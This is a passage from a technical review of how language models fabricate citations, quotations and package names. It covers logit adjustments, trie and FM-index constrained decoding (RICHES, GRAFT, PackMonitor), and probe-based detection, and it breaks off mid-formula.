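Supplying documents gives the adjustments some evidence, but each part of a reference can have support while the combination is false. Suppose the prompt contains two invented records:

- Ito and Brandt, "Sediment in alpine lakes"
- Okafor and Lind, "Erosion of river banks"

A reference to "Erosion of river banks" by Ito and Brandt is a fabricated citation, although every token in it comes from the prompt. Static boosting gives the same bonus to every one of those tokens. Unequal bonuses don't solve the problem either. Here the author lists have total bonuses of 2.0 and 1.5, and the titles have 3.0 and 4.0:

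| | "Sediment in alpine lakes" (3.0) | "Erosion of river banks" (4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ito and Brandt (2.0) | 5.0, true | 6.0, false |
| Okafor and Lind (1.5) | 4.5, false | 5.5, true |

The scores of the two true references add up to 10.5, and so do the scores of the two false ones. The sums would be equal for any bonuses, because each contains both author lists and both titles once. No set of fixed bonuses can therefore rank both true references above both false ones. The same argument applies to ReWEIGH's penalties, which it calculates once and stores. Fixed penalties are harmless in a caption, since whether a picture contains a fork doesn't depend on the caption's other words, but in a citation, whether "Ito" is correct depends entirely on the title that goes with it.

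The proof doesn't apply to context-aware decoding and token-aware boosting, because their adjustments depend on the text already written. The model's ordinary logits also depend on that text, so a model may copy the right combination under any of these methods, but fixed bonuses don't help it do so. The number of possible mistakes also grows quickly. Five records with four distinct fields each allow 625 combinations, and only five are real.

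Models appear to rarely mix up sources when they only have to give a passage number. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) examined 30 answers from a model trained to cite supplied passages. Crediting the wrong passage accounted for 5.26% of the citation errors, and misreading the right passage for 63.16%. A full reference has more parts to confuse, but no comparable figure exists for full references.

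Models working without access to sources often write citations whose parts don't match. In a test with 265 mixed titles, *ArxEval* (2025) found that models gave a valid DOI 17.75% of the time on average, and none of those DOIs belonged to the title the model had written beside it. The test was unusually difficult and the models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But they show that checking only whether an identifier exists can miss every such mismatch.

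Errors in different fields also tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch measured field errors in search-enabled models, scoring about eight fields per entry. If those errors had been independent, only about 24% of entries would have been entirely correct. The actual share was about twice as high, partly because the author, title and venue are often wrong together when the model gives the record of a different paper. Correcting only the author in such an entry would make it worse, because the entry would then describe a paper that doesn't exist.

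### How errors combine in published references

Ansari's 100 references come from a scan of 4,841 NeurIPS papers by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software. People at the company checked each one that the software flagged. Ansari then gave every reference a main error and an additional one:

| Type of error | Main error | Additional error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | 1 |
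| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder left unfilled | 2 | 4 |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | 63 |

The procedure assigned two codes to every reference, so all 100 were bound to combine several kinds of error, which the paper presents as a critical finding. The categories also overlap. "Everything invented" is supposed to include the identifier, but Ansari puts a made-up paper called "Mineclip" in that category, and its identifier leads to a real, unrelated paper. Ansari was the only coder, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

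The individual examples are better evidence than the totals. The corrupted MuSR reference had the right title but five separate errors. It left out two authors, added one who had not worked on the paper, and gave the wrong conference and year. If an adjustment had an 80% chance of correcting each error independently, it would correct the whole reference only 33% of the time. Correcting a single field would not fix any of the 66 references with nothing real in them.

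In another case, nine power-system researchers had published a paper together in 2020, but the reference gave the wrong title, volume and page range. A method that checked only whether the names belonged together would miss these errors.

One false reference, to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", may have come from the training text. Ansari also found it in an early version of an unrelated preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. But an author could instead have copied it, or two models could have invented it separately.

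### Penalties move probability to rivals

Lowering one token's logit raises the probability of every other token, whether or not those tokens are correct. Suppose a model is about to write an author's name and has three candidates, of which only Ivanova is right. The table shows a penalty of 2 on Marsh alone, and then on both false names:

| Candidate | Before | Penalty on Marsh | Penalty on Marsh and Doyle |
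|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh (false) | 50% | 12% | 22% |
| Doyle (false) | 30% | 53% | 13% |
| Ivanova (true) | 20% | 35% | 65% |

After the penalty on Marsh, greedy decoding selects Doyle, so one fabricated citation replaces another. The penalty works only if it applies to both false names and the true name, Ivanova, is already fairly probable. If Ivanova had started at 0.1%, a penalty of 2 on every other token would have raised it only to about 0.7%.

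These adjustments can also introduce new errors in image captions. On LLaVA-1.5, Jeong and colleagues found that ReWEIGH removed 329 mentions of absent objects from the original captions but introduced 198 new ones, offsetting 60% of the improvement. Both counts include changes later in the caption, since changing one word can alter everything after it.

A caption is also easier to cut short than a reference. If the model has no good word for the next object, it can end the sentence, and the caption is still true. Once a model has written two authors, a year and "Journal of", it has to name a journal. It can leave out page numbers or a DOI without much harm, but not the title. Two of the published references in Ansari's collection had unfilled fields. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and listed its identifier as still to come.

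### Small error rates add up in a quotation

A quotation is exact only if every token is right. Suppose a model that samples its output has a 99% chance of copying each token correctly, given that all the earlier ones are correct. Its chance of copying a 40-token quotation exactly is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%.

| Chance per token | 10 tokens | 40 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
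| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Greedy decoding would copy all of these passages perfectly, because it always picks the most probable token, which here is the correct one at 99%. It makes errors only where a wrong token is the most probable, so it fails on the same passages every time. This is another reason to compare any adjustment with greedy decoding before concluding that the adjustment improves quotations.

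Boosting tokens that appear in the source only helps prevent errors that use tokens from outside it. Suppose the model gives the correct token a 99% probability at each step, so the chance of an exact 40-token quotation is 67%. If the remaining 1% is on tokens that aren't in the source, a logit bonus of 2 raises that chance to 95%. If it is on other tokens from the source, which get the same bonus, the chance stays at 67%.

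Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *VetScore* (2026) measured how often excerpts in answers to veterinary questions exactly matched the supplied sources. The rate was 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the failures were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, and boosting might prevent some of the paraphrases. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gives an example of a mistake that boosting would not prevent. When GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage, it joined text from places that were not next to each other. The words came from the source, but the speaker had not said them in that sequence.

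Quoting from memory is much harder. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had a 0.07% probability of continuing a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, and a 41% probability of continuing it within five edits. The differences were in punctuation. A measure that tolerated small changes, as CHAIR does with synonyms, would overstate the model's chance of quoting this passage exactly by a factor of over 500.

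An exact quotation is also less likely to support a long claim than a short one. In the test with clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues found that exact quotes from GPT-5.4 mini fully supported 77.2% of its claims of under 25 words, but only 51.5% of those with 35 words or more. Longer claims usually contain more that needs support. A method that scores individual tokens does not compare the quotation with the claim.

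### Checking a reference requires an open-ended search

CHAIR can score thousands of captions automatically because its images are already labeled for all 80 kinds of object. Jeong and colleagues relied on this to tune ReWEIGH. For each model, they tried 18 combinations of settings on 500 images, or 9,000 captions.

The same procedure with three references per answer would produce 27,000 references to check. In the study of citation requests, Naboulsi could not verify 35.4% of 40,840 citations through databases. At that rate, about 9,600 of the 27,000 would remain unresolved. The database results agreed with hand labels in only 46% of a checked sample. Naboulsi points out that a closed test environment can't establish whether a reference exists, because that depends on the whole published literature.

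Better checking tools weaken this objection but don't remove it. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a system that detected 97.1% of 957 known fabricated references. It tries saved records, links in the reference, eight scholarly sources and a general web search in turn, stopping as soon as it confirms that the reference is real. Fabricated references usually go through every stage, so they take the longest to check. That is acceptable for a finished bibliography but far too slow to repeat for every candidate token. The system also has a category for cases the evidence can't settle, which CHAIR doesn't need because its objects are labelled.

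### Where the methods might still transfer

Two settings avoid several of these limits. In the first, the prompt contains the sources. Context-aware decoding can then contrast the model's predictions with and without the document, and a program can check the citation against the supplied records. Because the model is copying existing text, the correct token is usually among its candidates. Context-aware decoding might help most when the document conflicts with what the model learned in training, for example when the model learned a preprint's year but the user has supplied the journal version.

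ReWEIGH would need more changes. At a picture position, the output head ranks words that describe the picture highly. At a text position in the network's last layers, it mostly predicts the next word. A common phrase in the document would therefore receive strong evidence because it is easy to predict, while an unusual surname might receive weak evidence even though the document contains it. This is an inference from how language models work, and an experiment could prove it wrong. Searching the document for the surname would be more reliable.

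The other promising setting is the point where a citation begins. Suppose a model has finished a claim and has a 70% chance of opening a bracket for a citation and a 30% chance of writing a full stop. A penalty of 2 on the bracket reduces its probability to 24% and raises the full stop's to 76%. The penalty now favors leaving out the citation rather than inventing another author, and the model has not yet started any fields that it must fill. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly proposes penalizing or banning likely made-up references and URLs unless certain conditions are met.

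A constant penalty would suppress real citations along with invented ones, so the size of the penalty has to depend on whether the model knows a suitable work. Some evidence suggests that models contain such a signal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) found internal representations of whether a model recognises an entity. Changing them could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent facts about ones it didn't. Those questions already named the entity, but a model that is about to cite a work has not yet named it, so the signal may be weaker or absent at that point.

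### An experiment to test the transfer

A useful experiment would test both settings on open models of several sizes, since the methods need access to logits and sometimes to internal activations. It should use tasks with known answers rather than open-ended searches.

In the source-in-the-prompt setting, each prompt would contain five bibliographic records, each with a short passage. The model would write a paragraph that cites two of the works in full and quotes one sentence exactly. Half the records would be invented, so that the model couldn't rely on memory. The other half would be real records with one detail changed, such as the year, so that what the model had memorized would conflict with the prompt. Some records would have similar titles or share an author, to make the model more likely to mix them up. A program could classify every reference as correct, corrupted or fabricated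 and compare every quotation with its passage.

In the closed-book setting, the model would be given a title and asked to name the authors. *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (2024) has a suitable prompt that asks for the full author list and tells the model to output "PASS" if it is uncertain. The titles would include well-known papers, obscure ones and invented ones, for which "PASS" is the only right answer. The penalty would apply to the first token of an author's name and would grow as the model's internal signal of recognition weakened. This task tests whether the model recognizes a work named in the prompt, so a positive result would still need a follow-up in which the model chooses what to cite.

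Every condition would use greedy decoding, and the controls would isolate other explanations for an improvement:

| Condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with no adjustment | The usual method already does as well |
| Random noise with the same average and spread as the adjustment | Any disturbance of the logits would help |
| The adjustment calculated from another prompt's documents | The method discourages certain words in general |
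| The same penalty at the start of every author list | The model makes fewer errors only because it answers less often |
| The closed-book penalties shuffled between questions | The signal doesn't identify the works that the model knows |

The noise must be drawn separately for each token in the vocabulary, because the softmax cancels any value added equally to all of them. If the adjustment includes a plausibility constraint, the noise condition needs the same one. Bendre and colleagues averaged their noise results over three runs, which is a sensible minimum. The closed-book comparison also needs a condition with an abstention prompt and no penalty, since changing the prompt is easier and reduces fabrication on its own.

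The main result should be the number of entirely correct references alongside the number of fabricated ones, because counting only fabrications would reward a model for giving no references. The researchers should also count the errors each method removes and introduces, and compare methods at the same rate of abstention. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 10% to 7%, they would need about 1,350 independent references per condition. Using the same prompts in every condition would probably reduce that number.

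The adjustments would pass if they beat greedy decoding and every control on prompts not used to choose the settings. A gain seems most likely for small models copying from supplied documents, because they still often make copying errors. The strongest models have less room to improve at this task. For closed-book references, the shuffled-penalty control matters most, because a penalty that works equally well when applied to the wrong questions is just an inefficient way to make the model cite less.

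## Restricting output to text that exists

The adjustments described so far make tokens more or less likely, but any token can still be chosen if its logit is high enough. Constrained decoding rules some tokens out. A program holds a collection of permitted strings, such as paper titles, and at each step it masks every token that can't continue one of them by setting its logit to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the masked tokens a probability of zero and divides all of the probability among the others.

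### A tree of four titles

The program needs a quick way to find the permitted tokens. For a list of titles, the usual tool is a prefix tree, or *trie*, which stores shared beginnings only once. Suppose the collection contains four invented titles:

- Erosion of river banks
- Erosion of river banks after floods
- Erosion in alpine valleys
- Sediment in alpine lakes

If each word is one token, the trie permits these choices:

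| Text so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Erosion, Sediment |
| Erosion | of, in |
| Erosion of | river |
| Erosion of river | banks |
| Erosion of river banks | after, end of title |
| Erosion in | alpine |
| Sediment | in |

The remaining steps have only one option each. The model can't write "Erosion of coastal cliffs", because "coastal" never follows "Erosion of" in the collection. It also can't stop at "Erosion of river", because the end-of-title token is available only where a title is complete.

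The strings can also be complete references. In a trie built from these, only Ito and Brandt's own title can follow their names. The fixed bonuses in the previous section could not stop a model from joining Ito and Brandt's names to Okafor and Lind's title, and neither could separate tries for authors and titles.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied constrained decoding to the names of software packages, which models invent much as they invent references. It allowed only the 706,618 names in PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The program applies the mask only when the model names a package in an installation command, not when it writes explanations or ordinary code. Without the mask, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages that five small open models recommended did not exist. The mask reduced this to zero and made responses take 7% to 28% longer. The zero follows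 from the design, so it doesn't show whether the model replaced invented names with the right ones.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking can also lead a model to a title it considers unlikely. Suppose the model's favourite title is "Erosion of coastal cliffs", which isn't in the collection. Before masking, it gives these probabilities:

- At the start, "Erosion" has 70% and "Sediment" 30%.
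- After "Erosion", "of" has 90% and "in" 10%.
- After "Erosion of", "coastal" has 90% and "river" 10%.
- After "Erosion in", "alpine" has 10%, and words that lead to no listed title have the rest.
- After "Erosion of river banks", the end of the title has 80% and "after" 20%.

All other steps are certain. The first column below gives the product of the probabilities along each path. The second rescales those products to add up to 100%, which shows what the model would choose if it could compare the four whole titles. The last shows what happens when the program masks one token at a time.

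| Title | No mask | Rescaled | Masked step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion of river banks | 5.0% | 13.6% | 50.4% |
| Erosion of river banks after floods | 1.3% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| Erosion in alpine valleys | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Sediment in alpine lakes | 30.0% | 81.1% | 30.0% |

The model assigns the lake paper six times the probability of the river-bank paper, but with masking it outputs the river-bank paper more often. "Erosion" had a high probability mainly because of the coastal title, which doesn't exist. The mask blocks "coastal" only after the model has written "Erosion of", and the only word it can write next is "river".

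*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves that the possible distortion grows with the share of probability that the model gives to strings outside the collection. The risk is therefore greatest for obscure subjects, where a model may put most of its probability on titles that don't exist. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distortion affects even a model with perfect knowledge of which documents are relevant, because the probability of a first token includes every document that starts with it, even those outside the collection.

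Ye and colleagues' correction keeps the mask but rejects some of the results:

1. Sample a title with the mask on. At each step, record how much probability the permitted tokens had before masking.
2. Multiply these shares together to get the title's weight.
3. Accept the title with a probability equal to its weight. Otherwise, start again.

In the example, the lake paper has a weight of 1, because the mask never blocked anything on its path. The other three titles each have a weight of 0.1. A single attempt therefore produces and accepts the river-bank paper 50.4% × 0.1 = 5.04% of the time and the lake paper 30% of the time. This restores the model's original preference for the lake paper.

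The four titles had 37% of the model's probability, so this takes 2.7 attempts on average. If they had only 0.1%, it would take 1,000, so the method sets a maximum number of attempts. If it rejects them all, it draws that many again and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. This leaves some distortion, which shrinks as the maximum rises.

Ye and colleagues tested the correction on about 5.9 million Wikipedia titles. With up to four attempts, the average score for matching a name in a text to the right title rose from 0.768 to 0.800 for one model and from 0.776 to 0.789 for another. These gains are modest, and the method can only restore the relative probabilities the model gave the listed titles, which may favor the wrong one.

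In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead develop several partial outputs at once and use a small statistical model to look ahead, estimating how likely each is to reach a permitted ending. The program then copies the promising ones and drops the rest. In a test where a model had to write calls to software functions, four partial outputs with look-ahead gave 70.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for sixteen with an ordinary mask. But look-ahead with a statistical model of that size made generation about ten times slower than unconstrained generation. The researchers say that, as far as they know, production systems, including OpenAI's programming interface, use ordinary masking.

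### RICHES: quoting from anywhere in a corpus

A trie matches each string from its beginning. To quote from the middle of a document, a program must look up what can follow a phrase wherever it occurs. Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, used a data structure called an FM-index for this. Their system, RICHES, writes an answer and finds evidence for it in one continuous output.

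Suppose the corpus is "The bridge reopened in May. The tunnel reopened in June." If we list the text from each word to the end and sort the list alphabetically, the two entries that begin with "reopened in" are next to each other. The words that follow, "June" and "May", are the permitted continuations. After "tunnel reopened in", only "June" is permitted. An FM-index stores this kind of sorted list in compressed form. The time to find the permitted tokens depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, not the size of the corpus.

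A year earlier, the same three researchers had used an FM-index in *1-PAGER* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2023). That system wrote key phrases until few documents contained them all, and each new phrase had to occur in a document that contained all the previous ones. Its top passage was right for 46.3% of questions with this constraint, compared with 29.3% without it.

RICHES alternates between free and constrained text. The model first freely writes a few keywords about what it needs. It then writes a special marker, which switches the mask on, followed by a statement from the corpus. A closing marker switches the mask off. When asked what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, RICHES first produced a statement that Shirley Temple had played the part. It then wrote new keywords, produced a statement that she had served as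 Chief of Protocol of the United States, and gave the answer.

The constraint sometimes corrected the model's factual errors. Without it, the model answered that Jerry Orbach had played Ben Stone in the television series *Law and Order*, but with the constraint it correctly named Michael Moriarty.

### Why RICHES uses beam search

Greedy decoding can't go back if a likely beginning leads only to unlikely endings. In the four-title example, it would write "Erosion of river banks". Beam search keeps several partial outputs, called beams, and extends them side by side. With two beams, it would keep "Erosion of" at 63% and "Sediment in" at 30%. At the next step, "Erosion of river" drops to 6.3% while "Sediment in alpine" stays at 30%, so beam search chooses the lake paper. This works only if the program scores the beams with the model's original probabilities, not with those rescaled after masking.

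On questions that people had typed into Google, RICHES's answer score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) rose from 19.3 with one beam to 35.8 with five and 40.2 with ten. RICHES used beam search only for the constrained parts. When it also used beam search for the free keywords, the beams filled up with slight variations in wording, and the score fell to 36.9.

Beam search is less suited to finding many sources at once. Wu and colleagues prove that when relevance is spread thinly over many documents, beam search can find the best document but miss most of the other relevant ones. Those documents may each start with a different unlikely token, so beam search discards them before reaching the part that makes them relevant.

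### What RICHES achieved

The main tests used Google's PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, without extra training. The table compares RICHES with the same model answering from memory and with a system that alternated between the model and a separate search engine. A program assigned the support score, also out of 100, by judging whether the evidence supported the answer.

| Questions | From memory: answer | Separate search: answer / support | RICHES: answer / support |
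|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 41.4 | 34.4 / 66.8 | 40.2 / 59.2 |
| HotpotQA (two steps) | 39.1 | 34.2 / 30.9 | 41.0 / 36.5 |
| MuSiQue (two to four steps) | 18.3 | 17.5 / 38.4 | 19.1 / 39.6 |

RICHES answered about as well as the model did from memory, and it also supplied evidence. The paper reports that RICHES beat separate search by 15 points on HotpotQA and 11 on MuSiQue, but these gains appear to come from comparing RICHES on a larger version of PaLM 2 with separate search on the smaller one. With the same model, the gains were 6.8 and 1.6 points. All the evidence came from Wikipedia, which the model had seen extensively in training, so these results may not carry over to unfamiliar documents.

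The evidence also can't be assumed to quote Wikipedia, because the index contained 256 million short statements that another model had written from Wikipedia passages. RICHES could reproduce one of these exactly even if its wording never appeared in Wikipedia, and presenting it as Wikipedia's words would then be a fabricated quotation. When the index held original sentences instead, the share of questions with the right evidence in first place fell from 33.9% to 20.6%.

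Original sentences are harder to generate than rewritten statements because the model has to write them from the beginning, and the relevant part may come at the end. For example, when the question was who held the most world records, the Wikipedia sentence with the answer began with the number of records Ashrita Furman has set, and the fact that this number is itself a record came only afterwards. The rewritten statement starts with Furman's name and answers the question directly.

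The researchers also examined 50 HotpotQA questions that RICHES got wrong. In 52% of them, the right statement was in the index but the search didn't find it. In 40%, the statement was missing or made no sense out of context. In the other 8%, the model's answer went beyond the evidence.

### GRAFT: generating identifiers of scientific papers

*GRAFT* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a description of one paper and generates the identifiers of related ones. Its collection contains 11,359 papers on language processing. A language model summarised each paper's problems, methods, results and contributions in about sixteen short statements, and the first twelve tokens of each statement serve as an identifier. The system uses 50 beams to search tries that hold all 184,288 identifiers, and every complete identifier leads to a real paper.

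The model initially could not find every paper in the trie. The researchers trained it on pairs of related papers, and with the simplest choice of pairs, 16% of the collection never appeared as a target, so the model never learned to generate those papers' identifiers, even though the trie allowed them. Adding pairs for these papers fixed this, but the model still needs retraining before it can return newly added papers.

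Because a valid identifier can belong to an irrelevant paper, GRAFT also drops any result that a graph of related papers doesn't connect to the query. This raised recall, the share of all related papers that appear in the first 20 results, from 28.4% to 32.2%. But part of that gain came from the test's design, because the same graph defined which papers counted as related. The complete system reached 32.6%, compared with 35.7% for a search of the graph itself.

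A test on 500 papers from outside the collection is more convincing because it compared the results with those papers' own bibliographies. GRAFT's recall was 54.8%, against 50.1% for the graph search and 30.9% for a standard keyword search.

### Tries with millions of entries

Bibliographic catalogues are much larger than GRAFT's collection, and a large trie can slow generation. Programs usually keep the trie in the computer's main memory, while the model runs on a separate chip, so the chip has to wait for the list of permitted continuations at every token.

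*Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) turns the trie into a table that the chip can read directly. Each row stands for a point in the trie, each column stands for a token, and each entry gives the point that token leads to. The table stores only the permitted combinations, so in the four-title example, the row for "Erosion" would have entries only under "of" and "in".

They used the method on YouTube to restrict a recommendation model to 20 million videos from the previous week. It added 0.033 milliseconds per token, or 0.25% of the running time, compared with 31.3 milliseconds for an ordinary trie. Ye and colleagues had earlier avoided the wait by searching a sorted list on the chip, but their method checks only the model's 50 most probable tokens, so it can miss a permitted continuation. Extending their search to every token took 34.1 milliseconds on the YouTube collection.

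The table takes about 90 megabytes per million videos, so 100 million entries would need about 9 gigabytes. Titles would need more because they are usually longer than the eight-token video identifiers. Part of the speed comes from a grid of every possible pair of opening tokens. This grid has about 4 million cells with YouTube's 2,048 tokens, but would have over 16 billion with the 128,256 tokens of a Llama 3 model. A title trie would need another way to handle the first two tokens.

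### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished string is in the collection, but not that the model will finish it. In Dang and colleagues' test, with an ordinary mask and four partial outputs, about 5% of the outputs failed to form a valid function call in one standard format within the 128-token limit. Titles are less of a problem because every path through the trie ends, so a title could be cut off only if it were longer than the limit.

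The guarantee also depends on the quality of the collection. A trie built from Google Scholar would have included the nonexistent paper with 43 citations that Tay described. Package lists have a similar weakness, because attackers can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious software under it. Once the name is on the official list, a mask built from that list permits it.

An existing string may also be irrelevant. RICHES's support scores in the table above ranged from 36.5 to 59.2, even though the constraint ensured that all the evidence was in the index. For a question about who the girl was in Green Day's "21 Guns", the evidence was "The girl in the music video is Teresa Lourenco." That statement was about a different song's video, but nothing in its wording showed this.

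The free text around a quotation can be wrong too. Asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible, RICHES produced statements that Sarah was 90 and Abraham 100 when Isaac was born, but its answer was "Sarah and Abraham". The mask applied only between the markers, so it had no effect on that answer.

The model can't cite a work that isn't in the collection, even one it learned well in training. If it has to cite something, it will cite another real work instead. This replaces a fabricated citation with a real one that doesn't support the claim, which is harder to catch.

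### Why abstention must be a permitted option

Masking hides the model's lack of a suitable source. Suppose someone asks for a paper on coral reefs, and the collection contains only the four titles above. Before masking, the model gives "Coral" 90%, a "no source" token 5%, "Erosion" 0.2% and "Sediment" 0.1%. The next table shows the probabilities after masking:

| Token | "No source" not permitted | "No source" permitted |
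|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 67% | 4% |
| Sediment | 33% | 2% |
| No source | 0% | 94% |

If the model cannot abstain, a paper to which it assigned almost no probability becomes the likely answer. 1-PAGER could end its output at any step, but PackMonitor requires at least one listed package name after an installation command. A model that has started the command must therefore name a package even if no suitable one exists.

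A model that is allowed to abstain may still not do so, as Naboulsi's abstention prompt showed. If the model in the coral example had assigned "no source" a probability of only 0.01%, it would nearly always have cited a paper on erosion or sediment.

The model should also be able to abstain partway through a title. After "Erosion of", the four-title trie permits only "river", even though the model gave that word a probability of just 10%. The program could offer abstention at every step and delete the unfinished title if the model chose it. It could also abstain automatically when the weight from Ye and colleagues' correction became very small, since that means the mask has blocked most of what the model would otherwise have written. However, the weight may also be low because the model has learned about the right paper but produces a slightly different title, so the threshold would need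 testing on works the model has learned about and works it hasn't.

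## Detecting fabrication from the model's own signals

A mask can keep a model from writing a title that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned about a suitable work. Other methods try to detect this from the model's repeated answers, its internal activations or the text of the reference.

### Asking a model who wrote the work it cited

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested for made-up references by asking models two kinds of question. A *direct* question asks whether a work exists. An *indirect* question asks who wrote it, and is repeated in several sessions that don't share any text. The model should give the same names each time if it has learned the reference, and will probably give different ones if it made the reference up. In one example, the model answered that "Communication Complexity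 and Applications: A Survey" existed, but then named three authors in one session and two entirely different ones in another.

Researchers asked six models for five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as real if a Bing search found the exact phrase. Four experts each checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 had the lowest share of invented titles, 46.8%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the highest, 76.7%.

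The score for the direct question was the share of "yes" among ten answers. For the indirect question, the model produced three author lists and then rated how much they overlapped.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, which earlier sections called the AUC. Here it is the probability that a random fabricated reference has a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Suppose two fabricated references have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three real ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fabricated reference has the higher score in five of the six fabricated-real pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

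On GPT-4, the question about authors had an AUROC of 0.878, and the simplest direct question had 0.887. The question about authors did better than the direct questions on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the two kinds of question gave the best result on every model, but neither kind worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error also happened when a model recognised a real title but couldn't name its authors.

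Agrawal and colleagues described their methods as only partially reliable and too computationally demanding for practical use, since the model must generate several more answers for every reference. They also concluded that a model can in some sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that better generation procedures might therefore help without new training. The Hillier and Lieberman case is a reason to be cautious about the word "know". Agreement between sessions shows that the model strongly associates a title with some names, which is common for real references but can also result from a similar title.

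### A probe trained on citations

Naboulsi read the activations of the assistant version of Tülu 3 8B directly, rather than inferring its internal state by asking it for more text. The data were 4,587 citations from the model's answers in the experiment on citation requests, of which 2,363 were fabricated and 2,224 were real. The probe averaged the activations over each citation's tokens and calculated a single score from the average.

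The first version was a general truthfulness probe, trained on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It separated new statements of the same kind with an AUROC of 0.947, but on citations its AUROC was 0.434. That is slightly below chance, but the difference means little, because Naboulsi got AUROCs from 0.398 to 0.625 after shuffling the training labels and refitting the probe twenty times. No layer gave an AUROC above 0.528 on citations.

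A second probe of the same type was trained on half of the citations and tested on the other half, which came from different questions. Its AUROC was 0.886.

A probe could reach such a figure by detecting hard questions, because models fabricate more when the work is obscure. To control for this, Naboulsi estimated the difficulty of each question from how often the base model gave any citation in answer to it. A further predictor then estimated that difficulty from the same activations as the probe. If difficulty explained the probe's success, these measures should also have separated fabricated citations from real ones:

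| Predictor | AUROC, all test citations | AUROC, questions on obscure or nonexistent works |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on citations | 0.886 | 0.895 |
| Difficulty estimated from the activations | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| Difficulty measure itself | 0.504 | 0.572 |

The control is useful but crude. The base model answered each question only four times, so the measure has only five possible values. That model also included citations in only 21.3% of its answers, so the measure partly reflects how rarely it cites anything. The second column is stronger evidence, because the probe did just as well when all the questions were hard.

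None of this shows that the model represents a citation as fake. The activations at a citation's tokens also contain information about the text, such as whether a surname is rare or a title is famous. A probe can learn that famous titles are usually real even if nothing inside the model marks the others as invented. Naboulsi claims only that the activations contain a pattern that correlates with fabrication. The result also comes from one small model, compressed to fit a 12-gigabyte graphics card. The registered plan was to use the 70-billion-parameter version, but there was no money left to run it.

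### Separate signals for titles and authors

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested whether certain activation patterns in Qwen2.5-32B help cause errors by changing those patterns and checking whether the number of errors changed. They first trained a separate probe to detect errors in each part of a reference: title, authors, year, venue and DOI. The probes had AUROCs from 0.812 to 0.922 on their own fields, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A probe that detects wrong titles is therefore nearly useless for detecting wrong authors, and a corrupted reference could pass a check that covers only one field.

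They then looked for individual neurons that contributed more when a field was wrong. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, they selected 224 for titles, 78 for authors and between 30 and 129 for each of the other fields. They set the selected neurons to zero for one field at a time and had the model write new references:

| Field | Correct before | Correct with that field's neurons off | Correct with random neurons off |
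|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors were more often correct, but years and venues were less often correct. Each condition covered only about 100 references (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt), so the gains for titles and authors amount to six or seven references each and could be due to chance. Turning off the author neurons also reduced the share of correct titles to 69.1%.

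Amplifying the neurons had a larger effect. When the title neurons were amplified to four times their normal activation, only 4.7% of titles were correct. Chen and colleagues see this as the clearest evidence that these neurons cause errors. However, they tested random neurons only by switching them off, so it is unclear how much damage amplifying other neurons by the same amount would do. The method is of little use for repairing references so far, since more than three quarters of the author lists were still wrong.

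### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

The probes described so far work on finished citations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes, to detect invented entities, including people, organisations, dates and citations.

The training data came from long answers by five open models. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity in an answer and labelled it as supported or not, and every token took the label of its entity. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the vector of activations at token $i$, the probe estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity as

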